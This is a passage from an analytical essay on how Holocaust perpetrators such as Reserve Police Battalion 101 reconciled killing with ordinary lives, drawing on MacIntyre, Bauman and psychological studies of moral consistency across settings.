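Goldhagen had a better argument about conformity. Browning thinks that many men shot because they were afraid of looking like cowards. Goldhagen argued that if they feared being seen as cowards but not as "Jew-lovers", the unit must have agreed that the extermination was just. He wrote that if Germans had disapproved of it, pressure from comrades would not have made them kill against their will. This is a serious objection to Browning's view, but men can misjudge what their comrades think, especially when it is dangerous to ask. Browning pointed out that a policeman could abstain from shooting, but risked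 a court martial for undermining morale if he urged others to abstain. Even if most of the men had doubts, each might therefore have thought that the others approved.

### "To have remained decent"

On 4 October 1943 Himmler spoke for three hours to senior SS officers in Posen, in occupied Poland. He said that most of them knew what it meant to see a hundred, five hundred or a thousand bodies lying together. They had endured this and, apart from cases of human weakness, had "remained decent", he said, and this had made them tough (translation from the web page *Himmler's Posen speech*). He called it a glorious chapter in their history that nobody could ever write.

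Himmler explicitly limited this decency, saying that an SS man had to be honest, loyal and friendly "to members of our blood and to no one else" (The History Place, *Audio Excerpts from the speech given by Heinrich Himmler*). He still held the killers to rules, saying that the SS had a moral right to destroy the Jews but no right to enrich itself by so much as a fur, a watch or a cigarette. Hoffmann, who had written his letter eight months earlier, would have found little to object to in this.

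Two days later Himmler told a meeting of party leaders why the SS was also killing children. In the version quoted in *Himmler Speech*, he said he had not felt entitled to kill the men and let their children grow up to take revenge on "our sons and grandsons". The clerk in Battalion 101 had thought of his own three children at Łuków and asked to be excused from shooting, whereas Himmler used the same thought to justify the shooting.

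Himmler may have assured his subordinates that they were decent because he suspected they doubted it. He was also implicating them in the crime by making sure they could no longer claim ignorance of it. The speech, which was not given to the Hamburg reservists, is therefore better evidence of the morality the SS offered its men than of how many accepted it.

Two later writers developed this idea without relying on Goldhagen's history. In *The Nazi Conscience* (2003), the historian Claudia Koonz argued that the Nazis had an ethic and spread it successfully. It required self-sacrifice and loyalty, but only towards fellow members of the German *Volk*, or people. She thought teachers, officials and academic experts in race did more to spread it in the 1930s than crude hate propaganda, because they made the exclusion of Jews seem respectable. On this account, Germans had to get used, within a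 few years, to the idea that they owed their Jewish neighbours nothing, but they did not need to have dreamed of extermination for generations.

Harald Welzer, who had already interpreted Stangl as a man with a single morality, extended that reading to other killers in *Täter* ("Perpetrators", 2005). He argued that the frame within which people judged right and wrong had shifted, so that mass killing came to look like hard but necessary work. A man could still make moral distinctions within that frame, despising a comrade who stole or enjoyed the killing, pitying himself for having such a task, and taking his own discomfort as a sign that he was still a good person.

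Koonz and Welzer can explain more than Goldhagen with fewer assumptions. Their accounts do not require the killers to have hated Jews passionately, and they can accommodate a man who shot people all day and disliked it. On their accounts, a killer who was kind to his children would have compartmentalized by separating two classes of people. He did not have to separate his home life from his work, because the same rules applied in both places. This fits the officers who brought their wives to Poland rather well.

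The view that the killers believed they were doing right fits the older reservists less well than it fits a young SS man because, as Browning points out, the reservists had learned other standards before 1933. People can adopt a new morality within ten years, but they seldom forget the old one completely.

### Conscience or disgust?

Some of the men wept, many drank, and some vomited or slipped away. Goldhagen thought most of them were only squeamish, although their reactions could easily be read as a sign that they knew they were doing wrong. He compared them to people who eat meat but cannot bear a slaughterhouse, and to soldiers who are sick after their first battle. The battalion's medical orderly knew of nobody who had a nervous breakdown after Józefów, and the men were soon killing again.

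Disgust is an aversion to seeing or doing a thing, while conscience involves a judgment that the thing is wrong, whoever does it. Having somebody else do the killing out of sight should make a man feel better if he is merely disgusted, but not if he thinks it is wrong, because the victims still die.

By this test, much of what the policemen felt was disgust. One of them searched houses at Józefów and found Jews hiding behind false walls and underground. His orders were to shoot them there, but he had them taken to the marketplace, leaving other men to kill them. Goldhagen remarks that if he had objected to the killing, he could have pretended not to find them. Similarly, the battalion as a whole was horrified by the shootings at Józefów but far less troubled by putting people on trains to Treblinka.

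But blood and noise do not explain all of the men's distress. Trapp wept before the shooting began, and he stayed away from the forest. Many of the men found it harder to shoot women and children than grown men, although shooting a man is just as gruesome. The tailor who stopped after talking to a mother and daughter from Kassel had already completed a round of shooting. These reactions depended on who the victims were and whether they could have deserved to die, as we would expect of a conscience.

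Goldhagen drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that policemen who complained only about killing women and children must have had no objection to killing Jews in general. This seems perverse, because most moral codes treat killing a child as worse than killing a man, while the Nazi doctrine that every Jew was an enemy allowed no such distinction. Men who still made that distinction had kept something from an older morality, even if they hardly acted on it.

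The clearest case of conscience is Lieutenant Buchmann, who refused to take part the evening before the Józefów massacre, when there was nothing yet to disgust him. He also refused to join later actions in which he would not have had to shoot anyone himself. Kastenbaum is another case, at least by 1964, because nausea alone would not explain why he went back to the prosecutor's office twenty-two years after the massacre.

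The killers' drinking is almost no evidence of whether they believed they were doing right, because alcohol dulls guilt and disgust equally well. Heinen, the Luxembourger, recalled that when he and his friends met after the war, they talked, if at all, about the vodka that had got them through.

The killers' secrecy is more revealing, though mainly about how they expected other people to react. Himmler complained at Posen that millions of good Germans each knew one decent Jew who ought to be spared. If he was right, the public did not share the unconditional hatred Goldhagen attributes to it, and Himmler had a practical reason to keep quiet. He also compared this silence with the SS's silence about killing its own comrades in June 1934. *Heinrich Himmler’s speech at Posen* (Hicks, 2015) quotes the passage, in which Himmler says that those shootings "made everybody shudder" but that everyone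 would do the same again if ordered. The men of Battalion 101 who ordered photographs from the wall do not seem to have felt they had anything to hide, at least from one another.

The morality Himmler preached in effect made room for horror, since men who felt nothing would have had nothing to overcome. Tears and nausea are therefore evidence against Goldhagen's picture of eager killers, but hardly against Welzer's. This leaves Welzer's view open to the complaint that Lifton's critics made about doubling, that no behaviour could refute it. But there is some evidence against his view, because some killers seem to have judged the killing wrong while they were taking part. Stangl said that he and his colleague Michel had known at Sobibor that it was a crime, and Trapp came close to saying so in front of his whole battalion.

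Some of the killers believed in what they were doing. One member of a police battalion said after the war that it had not occurred to him that the orders could be unjust, because he had been convinced that the Jews were guilty. He was blaming the propaganda, but he was also admitting to racial hatred, which German courts could treat as a base motive and therefore as grounds for a murder conviction. Because the admission put him at legal risk, his statement deserves more trust than most of what the killers said.

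Many others may never have decided whether the killing was right. One policeman, whom Goldhagen himself considered honest, was asked why he had not accepted Trapp's offer. He said he had thought he could "master the situation", and that the Jews would not have escaped even if he had not taken part. He was thinking about whether he was up to the task. The critic Leon Wieseltier, who spoke after Goldhagen and Browning in Washington, had lost relatives to a police battalion near Drohobych in 1943. He said he would have liked to believe that the men who shot them were acting on an idea, but he doubted that such people were all "leading examined lives". He thought it was worse if some of them had killed for something less than conviction.

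## Do institutions divide people?

If many of the killers never asked themselves whether the killing was right, their working lives may have given them little occasion to ask. Doubling, changes of belief and moral disengagement all happen inside a person, but the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1999), in *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, looked first at how a society organises its roles. He argued that some societies divide people between their roles so thoroughly that people lose the ability to judge any of those roles. Lifton's earlier account was compatible with this view, since he called Auschwitz an atrocity-producing situation and thought that doubling happens within an institution that "encourages or even demands it".

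### The railwayman who did not ask

MacIntyre opens his lecture with an imaginary man he calls J, from the German *jemand*, "somebody". J's teachers taught him that a good person does the duties of his role and stays out of what doesn't concern him. MacIntyre considers this a parody of Plato, who described justice as each person doing his own work, and of Kant, who wanted people to do their duty for its own sake.

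J was a father, the treasurer of his sports club and, in wartime, a non-commissioned officer. He then made a career on the railways, where he scheduled trains, monitored the drivers and dealt with breakdowns. At first he was mildly curious whether his trains carried commuters or holidaymakers, pig iron or cattle. His superiors told him firmly to take no interest in such things, because they would distract him from his job. He got into the habit of not noticing what his trains carried, and kept that habit when the freight was munitions and the passengers were Jews on their way to extermination camps. When questioned later, he said that he had not known, that it was not for someone in his position to know, and that he had done his duty. MacIntyre asks us to assume that he was sincere.

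Sometimes a role does give a person good reason to ignore things. An examiner should give the prize to the candidate with the highest marks, even if the winner is arrogant and the prize will make him worse. But a clerk in a lost property office should not return a handgun to an owner he knows is dangerously paranoid, even though returning property is his job. We would sometimes blame the clerk even if he had not known about the paranoia, because he should have found out.

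J in effect claims to be like the examiner, while MacIntyre thinks he is more like the clerk. To agree with MacIntyre, however, we have to blame J both for his timetables and for failing to question the standards of his role. Everyone around him believed those standards were the best there were, and nobody he knew had questioned them.

### Executives, parents and citizens

MacIntyre's other main example is a real one from the 1970s, when he played a minor part in a study of how the American electric power industry made decisions that raised moral questions. The researchers noticed that executives answered substantially the same question somewhat differently depending on whether they thought they were speaking as executives, as parents and heads of households, or as concerned citizens, and that they seemed quite unaware of the difference. They could consider reducing the total consumption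 of power as a serious policy when they spoke as consumers or citizens, but not when they spoke as executives.

This was an incidental finding, and MacIntyre gives no figures for it. It is also not always wrong to answer differently in different roles, as the examiner shows. An executive might reasonably think that his company should sell electricity and that the government should decide how much the country uses. But he would know that he held both views and could explain how they fitted together, whereas the executives in the study had apparently never noticed that their answers needed explaining.

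Every society has different roles, but MacIntyre reserves the word "compartmentalization" for a more extreme separation that requires two further conditions. The first is that people insulate each sphere from the others, so that a consideration that would matter in one carries no weight in another. They do this with stock responses. If an executive at a policy meeting had proposed that the public use less power, his colleagues might have treated it as a joke or ignored it. If he had persisted, they would have stopped treating him as a participant and heard him as "background noise".

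The second condition is that people lack a setting where they can step back with others, judge the standards of all their spheres and act on their conclusions. MacIntyre thinks modern life makes such settings rare, partly because we meet different people in each sphere. A man's colleagues know him only as a colleague, and nobody is in a position to ask how his conduct at work fits with the rest of his life.

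He illustrates the result with a child's death in a car accident. For the family, nothing can make up for the loss. Executives of the company that made the car count the death as part of an annual rate that they accept in return for the benefits of selling cars. The family's lawyers put a price on it based on recent jury awards. Someone could go from the funeral to the company's offices and then to the law firm, adopting each attitude in turn, but only by temporarily excluding the other two.

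The first condition fits the Nazi cases well. The Auschwitz doctors let newcomers complain until they ran out of things to say. In Reserve Police Battalion 101, men cited weak nerves but hardly ever said the killing was wrong. The sociologist Stefan Kühl (2014), in *Ordinary Organizations*, points out that when policemen excused themselves on personal grounds, the killing could continue unimpeded.

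The second condition fits less well, because some of the killers had outside critics close to them. The wives of Stangl and Lieutenant Brand objected to what they heard about the killing, and both men cut the conversation short. The men shut out this criticism themselves, so their cases are closer to what MacIntyre goes on to say about responsibility than to his description of people with no one to turn to.

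### How far away were the victims?

J's training kept him ignorant, and so did his job, which he could do without seeing a passenger. Raul Hilberg, the historian who wrote the standard account of how the Germans destroyed the European Jews, stressed how many of the people involved worked this way. In a passage that the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman quotes in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), Hilberg wrote that most of them never shot or gassed anyone. The bureaucrats could destroy a people from their desks, where they "composed memoranda, drew up blueprints, talked on the telephone".

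Bauman thought that bureaucracy affected people differently depending on how close they were to the killing. Those nearby had to overcome their pity, and official orders, fixed routines and contempt for the victims helped them do it. Those farther away did not have this struggle because they did not see their work as a moral matter. He compared them to workers in an arms factory who are delighted that big new orders have saved their jobs, and who sincerely lament the massacres in a foreign war.

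He also draws on the philosopher John Lachs, who wrote that when one person acts on behalf of another, the two can do something terrible without either feeling that he has done it. The man who gives the order never experiences the act, so it hardly seems to be his, while the man who carries it out regards it as somebody else's act and himself as a blameless instrument.

Bauman explains the gas chambers in the same way. Men who shot people at the edge of a ditch could hardly overlook that their firing killed them. The administrators thought shooting was inefficient and bad for the men's morale, so they looked for a method that would put the victims out of sight. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which he told volunteers to give another person what they took to be electric shocks, give some support to the idea that distance matters. *Are We All Little Eichmanns?* (Jason, 2016), a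 review of Abram de Swaan's *The Killing Compartments* (2015), reports that more volunteers refused when they were in the same room as the supposed victim or had to hold his hand. De Swaan doubts that sane people would have believed a Yale laboratory was electrocuting anyone, but their disbelief would not easily explain why more of them refused when they were closer.

Not everyone involved in the gas chambers had this distance, though. The SS doctors at Auschwitz selected the victims face to face and supervised the gassing.

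Battalion 101 is an even bigger problem for the theory. Browning argues that a man who scheduled trains could avoid confronting mass murder, but the men at Józefów fired at point-blank range and were "quite literally saturated in the blood of victims". He concludes that dividing up the work cannot explain what they did.

But he concedes that it made the later large actions easier, because others did most of the killing, often out of the men's sight. He takes the men's sense that they had barely taken part in the deportations as strong evidence that division of labour had numbed them. Far more of the battalion's victims died at Treblinka than were killed by its own men. Distance therefore helps explain how the battalion could contribute to so many deaths, but not how the men began killing or why they later volunteered for the "Jew hunts".

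Browning describes another kind of distance, which can exist even when perpetrators are face to face with their victims. War divides the world into "our people" and the enemy, and together with racial stereotypes it can put victims outside the community to which a man thinks he has obligations. Bauman says much the same about Nazi propaganda. This kind of distance separates groups of people rather than parts of a person's life, so a policeman could have the same attitude toward Jews at home as at work.

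Camp guards saw their victims every day, often for months. In a chapter in *Destined for Evil?* (2005), the essayist Tzvetan Todorov notes that survivors counted only about five or ten percent of the guards as sadists. Benedikt Kautsky, a former Auschwitz prisoner, wrote that nothing would be more mistaken than to think of the SS as a horde driven by a thirst for cruelty. Todorov therefore needed another explanation for most of the guards. According to Kirkus Reviews on *Facing the Extreme*, his 1996 book about moral life in the camps, he traced their evil to the fragmentation and depersonalization of modern life, without excusing the individuals who committed it.

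Fragmentation may describe a guard who is tender with his children in the evening and brutal to prisoners the next morning, but it is less clear what it explains. Saying that the guard's life at home had no effect on his work only restates the puzzle. The broader claim that modern life is divided into separate parts applies to nearly everyone in an industrial country, so it doesn't explain why only a very few of them have worked in a camp.

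Kühl starts by observing that members of armies, police forces and other state organisations that used force carried out more than 99 percent of the killings of Jews, and that nearly all of them stopped killing once they left these organisations. He thinks Bauman makes such organisations seem too much like machines, when many of the shootings were improvised and some of the ghetto clearances were chaotic. The policemen broke rules, took initiative and expected one another to take part. In his view, belonging to the organisation made men with very different motives act alike.

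This explains Józefów better than distance does, because comrades' expectations are strongest when everyone is standing in the same clearing. But the 99 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since the state had organised the killing and would naturally have used its own forces. The men stopped killing when they left, which shows that most of them had no private urge to kill. But they might have stopped whether they had two sets of moral standards, one set that excluded Jews, or no considered view at all.

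De Swaan, whose book Jason reviews, argues that regimes set up places for killing apart from the rest of society, and that the killers mentally separate what they do there from their private lives. The regime helps them by using euphemisms, supplying alcohol and promising that nobody will be prosecuted. But de Swaan rejects the idea that almost anyone would have behaved the same way in these places, pointing out how differently the men in Browning's battalion behaved. An institution can evidently make it much easier for people to divide their lives, but people still do part of the dividing themselves.

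### Who is responsible for the division?

MacIntyre thinks a person needs two virtues, integrity and constancy, before he can have any others. Someone with integrity has the same moral character in every social setting and puts firm limits on how far he will adapt to a role. Someone with constancy pursues the same goods over long periods, even when his setting changes. Lieutenant Buchmann showed something like integrity when he refused, as both a businessman and an officer, to take part at Józefów.

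Integrity and constancy are not enough to make someone good. A committed Nazi could have both, being the same man at home and at work and serving the same cause for twenty years. MacIntyre claims only that the other virtues are impossible without these two, and a person whose standards change with the setting has neither.

MacIntyre rejects the plea that it is unfair to hold people fully responsible for what they do if their society has trained them to think only within their roles and given them nowhere to think outside them. He takes the plea seriously, but argues that the divided person is a "co-author" of his own division.

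MacIntyre points out that nobody disappears completely into his roles. Each person has to manage the change from one role to another, and people who do this smoothly are proud of being adaptable. A role also leaves its holder choices. A ticket-seller can be cheerful or sullen, careful or careless, so he has to consider how best to do the job. That can lead him to ask what standards he should judge by, and whether he should keep doing the job this way at all. MacIntyre thinks it takes a peculiar self-discipline to stop before reaching such questions and to avoid noticing that one's attitudes in different spheres conflict. Other people may give a man reasons to close his mind, but they cannot close it without his co-operation.

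How convincing this is depends on how much effort it takes not to ask. Bauman thought it took very little, since people naturally avoid worrying more than they have to. He seems right about those far from the killing. MacIntyre's description suits people who were close to it and knew enough to have something to shut out, such as the SS doctors, who needed drink and their colleagues' ready-made answers to get through their first weeks.

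Although J is supposed not to have known, MacIntyre considers him more responsible than the power company executives, because they were unaware of how they lived, while J had judged his way of life the best and could say so proudly. This argument is weak because, if J's teachers, superiors and friends all praised the same way of life, his pride in it does not show that he could have seen beyond it.

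Two claims in MacIntyre's lecture are also in tension. He says we may hold J responsible only if the best standards available to him would have allowed him to see what he ought to have seen. He also says people learn to question their standards by having others question them. If J never had such company, it is unclear how he could have refused to use an ability he had no chance to develop. *A compartimentalização da vida em papéis sociais* (Bertoncello, 2024), a study of MacIntyre's view of social roles, concludes that the social and cultural order shares the responsibility when people lack settings where others question their standards. MacIntyre agrees that the guilt belongs to a whole society as well as to J, but does not say whether this reduces J's share.

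A better case against J is that he had once been curious about what his trains carried, so he did not need a new moral theory to wonder about it. But when he stopped asking, they would have carried something like pig iron or cattle, and a young railwayman who drops that question on his superiors' advice has done nothing wrong. He could not have foreseen what the habit of not asking would later hide from him. If he is to blame, it must be for keeping that habit after what the trains carried had changed.

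So it matters a great deal whether J had any sign of the change, and MacIntyre does not tell us. If he had none, it is hard to see how he acted worse than any other scheduler who minds his own business. But his job included monitoring drivers and dealing with breakdowns, and it would be surprising if nobody had ever mentioned people locked in the wagons. Once he had heard something like that, his colleagues' failure to ask about it would be a poor excuse for his own. Their silence would have made the question harder to raise and perhaps dangerous, but it was a simple question, and he would certainly have asked it if he had thought his own children might be on the train.

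On that assumption J is guilty even though he did not know, as MacIntyre says, but of a lesser wrong than a man who knew. MacIntyre advises people in J's position to ask of their own society "what it needs you and others not to know". This is good advice, though someone brought up like J is among the least likely to think of asking.

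## How consistent is people's moral behaviour from one setting to another?

MacIntyre believed that modern life teaches people to keep the standards of one role out of another, but his real evidence was an incidental finding about power company executives. Psychologists and economists have since tried to measure how far moral behaviour varies between settings. They studied schoolchildren, paid volunteers, bankers and policemen. None of these people had taken part in an atrocity, so the results give some idea of how much inconsistency is normal. We need that baseline to judge whether a man who worked at Treblinka and was a kind father at home needs a special explanation.

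### Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave American children opportunities to cheat, to help others and to resist temptation, and recorded what the children did. *Vindicating virtue* (Croom, 2014) reports that they used 33 tests on 10,865 children aged 8 to 16 from 23 communities. The tests covered the classroom, the home, play and athletics. If honesty is a global trait, a child who is honest in one of these settings should tend to be honest in the others.

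The children's behaviour on one test only weakly predicted their behaviour on another. The average correlation between any two tests was about 0.20, and for altruism alone it was 0.23. A correlation of 1 would mean that two tests ranked the children identically, and 0 that one ranking gave no information about the other. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means that a child who was more honest than average on one test had a 56 percent chance of being more honest than average on the next, compared with 50 percent if the tests were unrelated.

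That shows a little consistency. Children also differed from each other within the same situation. According to an early report in Time, 3 percent of the 245 pupils May tested at a Manhattan school cheated even when teachers watched so closely that copying was practically impossible.

Croom also objects that the study's subjects were children. Moral behaviour seems to be more consistent in adolescents and adults. Critics have used the study to attack Aristotle's ethics, but Aristotle never thought that children already had the virtues. This is a fair reason not to apply the figure of 0.20 directly to a 39-year-old docker.

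### What averaging does

A single test is a bad measure of anyone's honesty. A child may have slept badly, or may be sitting next to a friend who knows the answers. Averaging many tests removes much of the effect of such circumstances.

Suppose that a child's score on each test is the sum of a general tendency to be honest and everything peculiar to that test. If we set the total variation between children at 1, a correlation of 0.20 between tests means that the general tendency accounts for 0.20 of it and the peculiarities for 0.80. Now average ten tests. The general tendency is the same in all ten, so its share stays at 0.20. The peculiarities partly cancel out, and their share falls to a tenth of what it was, or 0.08. The correlation between this average and the average of ten other tests is therefore

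0.20 / (0.20 + 0.08) = 0.71.

A child who is above average over ten tests now has about a 75 percent chance of being above average over the next ten.

With five tests, the same calculation gives 0.56, within the range of 0.50 to 0.60 that Croom reports for combined measures. His main example, a correlation of 0.61 for altruism, is less helpful than it looks. It is the correlation between children's total score for helping and their reputation. Teachers and classmates agreed closely about who was helpful (0.81), but they all knew the children from school, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the children behaved at home.

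Averaging over many tests supports the idea that some people are more honest than others in the long run, but it does not let us predict what someone will do on a particular occasion. Even a child's average over an unlimited number of tests would correlate only about 0.45 (the square root of 0.20) with the result of a single new test. This matters for the perpetrators because they made some of their most important choices on single occasions, such as when Trapp made his offer at Józefów, which lasted only a few moments.

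Averaging also doesn't show that people are consistent between spheres. The calculation treats everything peculiar to a test as noise that cancels out. But if a boy is reliably honest at home and dishonest at school, giving him more tests at school will not remove the difference. Suppose two tests in the same sphere correlate at 0.30 and two tests in different spheres at 0.10. However many tests we average in each sphere, the correlation between the boys' records at home and at school cannot exceed 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33.

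A low average correlation could therefore mean that children's behaviour varies from day to day, or that it is steady within each setting but differs between settings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) similarly distinguishes stability, behaving the same way whenever a similar situation recurs, from consistency, behaving the same way across different kinds of situation. John Doris and Gilbert Harman, the philosophers who have relied most on these findings, accept that people are fairly stable but deny that most are consistent.

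### Milgram's volunteers

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment is often taken as proof that decent people will do terrible things in the wrong setting. In the version he published in 1963, forty men aged 20 to 50 came to a laboratory at Yale for what they thought was a study of punishment and learning. Each man tested a "learner" in another room on pairs of words, and was told to give him an electric shock for every mistake, rising in steps from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, and the learner was working for Milgram. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 he stopped answering. If a man hesitated, the experimenter had four prods, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on".

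All forty went to at least 300 volts. Five stopped there, nine stopped at one of the next few levels, and 26 went on to the end.

These men did not simply enjoy giving shocks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another version in which two experimenters began to contradict each other at 150 volts, and the participants stopped either at once or one level later.

It is less clear how many of them thought the shocks were real. In a questionnaire Milgram sent out afterwards, only a little over half said they had fully believed it, and about another quarter said they had doubted it but thought the learner was probably being hurt. In 2020 the psychologist Gina Perry and three colleagues published an analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, which Milgram had left out of his book. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed in the shocks stopped earlier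 on average than those who did not.

If so, the usual figure of 65 percent overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. But we should be as careful with this testimony as with what the policemen told the Hamburg prosecutors. A man who had gone to 450 volts had an obvious reason to say afterwards, and perhaps to believe, that he had known the shocks were fake.

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher doubt that Milgram's experiment was about obedience. They point out that when Jerry Burger repeated part of it in 2009, nobody continued after hearing the last prod, the only one that is plainly an order. This is hard to explain if people were just following orders. Haslam and Reicher think that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific work, and wanted to help him do something worthwhile, which they call "engaged followership".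 With Joanne Smith, they asked psychologists and students to judge how strongly each version of the experiment would make people identify with the experimenter or with the learner. These judgments matched the levels of obedience well, though the psychologists probably knew Milgram's results already, which makes their judgments weaker evidence.

On this view, a participant kept his values in the laboratory. He thought that science was good and that he was serving it. He was more like the killers who, according to Welzer, saw their work as hard but necessary than like a man with a separate self for the laboratory.

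Milgram's experiment also doesn't show how consistent anyone is, because he observed each man once, in one place. The other well-known experiments in this tradition have the same limitation. John Darley and Daniel Batson sent forty seminary students past a man slumped in an alley, and 63 percent of those with time to spare offered help, compared with 10 percent of those who were late. Alice Isen and Paula Levin found that 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had not, though later researchers had trouble replicating this result. Small changes in a situation can evidently alter what many people do. But the few students who stopped when they were late may have been people who nearly always stop, and researchers would have had to observe them repeatedly in different situations to find out.

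### Zimbardo's guards

Philip Zimbardo's 1971 prison study seemed to show people's whole character changing with their role. Upton (2009) gives the usual account in *Virtue Ethics and Moral Psychology*. Zimbardo chose 21 healthy young men and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners in a basement at Stanford University. One of the guards had described himself as a pacifist before the study. On the second day, the guards put down a rebellion by spraying the prisoners with a fire extinguisher, stripping them and putting the ringleaders in solitary confinement. Later they made prisoners clean toilets with their bare hands. Zimbardo had planned a two-week study but ended it after six days.

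Browning relied on this study in *Ordinary Men* and remarked that Zimbardo's cruel, middling and kind guards closely resembled his own three groups of policemen.

In 2019 the French researcher Thibault Le Texier published *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, based on the study's archives and interviews with 15 participants. He found that the researchers had given the guards precise instructions about how to treat the prisoners but had not told them that they were subjects too, so the guards could reasonably think their role was to help produce results. Zimbardo had taken much of the design from a mock prison that some of his students had run three months earlier, and his data collection was patchy and one-sided.

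This makes the study close to worthless as a measurement of what ordinary men do when given power. The prisoners' distress may have been real, but a guard who bullies them because the researchers want a harsh prison is helping the researchers, which is what Haslam and Reicher think Milgram's volunteers were doing. Browning's account loses a parallel but little else, because he based his three groups on the interrogations.

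### Agreeable and obedient

Milgram was sure that obedience depended partly on personality and not only on the situation, but he admitted that he had not found the connection. In *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015) looked for it in people who had taken part in a fake French television game show.

The contestants were ordinary adults from the Paris area, and each received 40 euros. On a stage, in front of an audience, they put questions to a man they could hear but not see, and punished his wrong answers with shocks that rose from 20 to 460 volts. The host, who presented the weather on national television, urged them on when they hesitated. In the standard version, 81 percent continued to 460 volts. When the host left the stage early on, only two of seven contestants did.

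About eight months later, an interviewer telephoned the participants for what seemed to be an unrelated opinion poll, and 66 of them answered a personality questionnaire. Those who scored higher on agreeableness and conscientiousness tended to have given stronger shocks (correlations of 0.26 and 0.34). People who placed themselves further left politically tended to have given weaker shocks, as did women who had taken part in strikes and protests or were more willing to do so.

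These traits usually go with being a good parent and a considerate colleague. Bègue and colleagues note that Hannah Arendt described Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the camps, as having a perfectly desirable attitude towards his family and friends. Their finding suggests how someone with a consistent temperament can behave well in one place and badly in another. A man who dislikes upsetting people and does what others expect of him will probably be pleasant at home. In the studio he will keep pressing the button, because he feels the host's expectations most. Lifton similarly portrays Ernst B. as a man in search of acceptance.

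However, I would not put too much weight on a sample of 66 people. For agreeableness, the data are compatible with correlations from almost nothing (0.03) to fairly strong (0.47).

The participants also described their own personalities, and nobody observed how they treated their families. Bègue and colleagues mention another experiment in which participants could refuse or report an unethical request, and no standard personality measure predicted who would do so.

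General traits do predict some kinds of wrongdoing. Psychologists had already found that people who score high on Honesty-Humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed, cheat less in experiments. In *Who lies?*, Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 16 such studies to measure the link more precisely.

### Bankers who thought about work

None of these studies of adults compared two parts of the same person's life, but Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) came closer in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and 80 from other banks, and randomly assigned them to answer questions about either their jobs, such as how long they had worked in banking, or their leisure. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online, knowing before each toss whether heads or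 tails would earn them 20 dollars.

Nobody could tell whether a particular banker had lied, but an honest group should win about half its tosses. The bankers who had been thinking about their leisure reported winning about half, while those who had been thinking about their jobs reported winning 58.2 percent, according to Chicago Booth Review (2015). If the second group actually won half their tosses, they must have lied about roughly one in six of the tosses they lost. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 133 people from other industries, thinking about work made no difference.

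This looks like a small, measurable case of compartmentalization, in which the same kind of person is honest as a private individual and less honest as a banker. The effect may not be limited to banks. Maréchal told Scientific American (*Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*) that he and his colleagues had found prison inmates more likely to cheat at coin tossing when reminded of their criminal past.

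But Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, ran nearly the same experiment with 620 bankers in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East, and found no significant difference between those who had thought about work and those who had thought about leisure. In the Asia Pacific sample, both groups reported more wins than a fair coin would give, so these bankers seem to have cheated a little whether they had thought about work or leisure.

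The difference could have several causes. The original team had mainly studied an investment bank, while both banks in the new study were commercial. In the Middle East, the questions may not have made people think about banking. When the researchers checked this by asking them to complete words with missing letters, many wrote "cooker", a common local word for a stove, instead of "broker". The selection of banks is a bigger problem, because banks with something to hide had good reason to decline to take part. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019) reports that only two of the 27 institutions the team approached agreed to participate.

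Some workplaces may make people less honest than they are in private, but we cannot assume that banks in general do. Even the original experiment compared different people who had answered different questions, not the same people at work and at home.

### Infidelity and misconduct at work

Researchers can also study the separation by checking whether people who break trust in one sphere break it in another. In 2015 hackers published the customer records of Ashley Madison, a website for married people seeking affairs. In *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings*, the finance researchers Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019) matched the names and billing addresses of paying customers to the records of people whose conduct at work they could check.

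They began with 960 male Chicago police officers who had at least one upheld complaint or at least five complaints in all. They compared each with an officer of similar age and experience in the same district who had a clean or nearly clean record. They did the same for 1,319 male financial advisers with a record of misconduct, and for people whom the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, had sued for fraud and similar offences.

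| Group | Paying users among those with misconduct or accused of it | Paying users in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago police officers | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Financial advisers | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Fraud defendants, compared with financial advisers | 4.1% | 2.3% |

In the fourth setting, Griffin and colleagues studied the chief executives and finance chiefs of large American companies. About 5.6 percent of companies faced a shareholder lawsuit or had to correct their accounts in a given year. The risk was about twice as high when either executive was a paying user.

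These findings count against a strict separation of spheres. The pattern among the police held when the researchers left out complaints about domestic abuse and other off-duty behaviour, so they were not simply counting bad behaviour at home twice. A reckless temperament might explain both the affairs and the misconduct, but that trait would itself cross from one sphere to the other. It is also possible that people careless enough to pay for an affair with their own credit card are easier to catch at work.

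The link is nevertheless weak. About 28 of the 960 officers with bad records (under 3 percent) had paid for the website, compared with about 12 of the others. The correlation is about 0.06, although it could not have been much above 0.15 because so few people used the site. Learning that an officer was a customer would be a reason to look at his record more closely, but learning that he was not would reveal almost nothing. Most unfaithful husbands never used the site, so it is hard to tell whether the real connection between infidelity and misconduct is stronger or weaker than this.

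People can be selective even within a marriage. The 2022 study *Money lies and extramarital ties* distinguishes between spouses who had deceived their partners about money, those who had been unfaithful, and those who had done both. Spouses with a strict idea of what counts as cheating had 36 percent lower odds of having done both rather than neither. Behaviour seems to depend on what people think a standard forbids as well as how firmly they hold it, though someone who has already cheated may also prefer a looser definition.

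### How much separation is normal?

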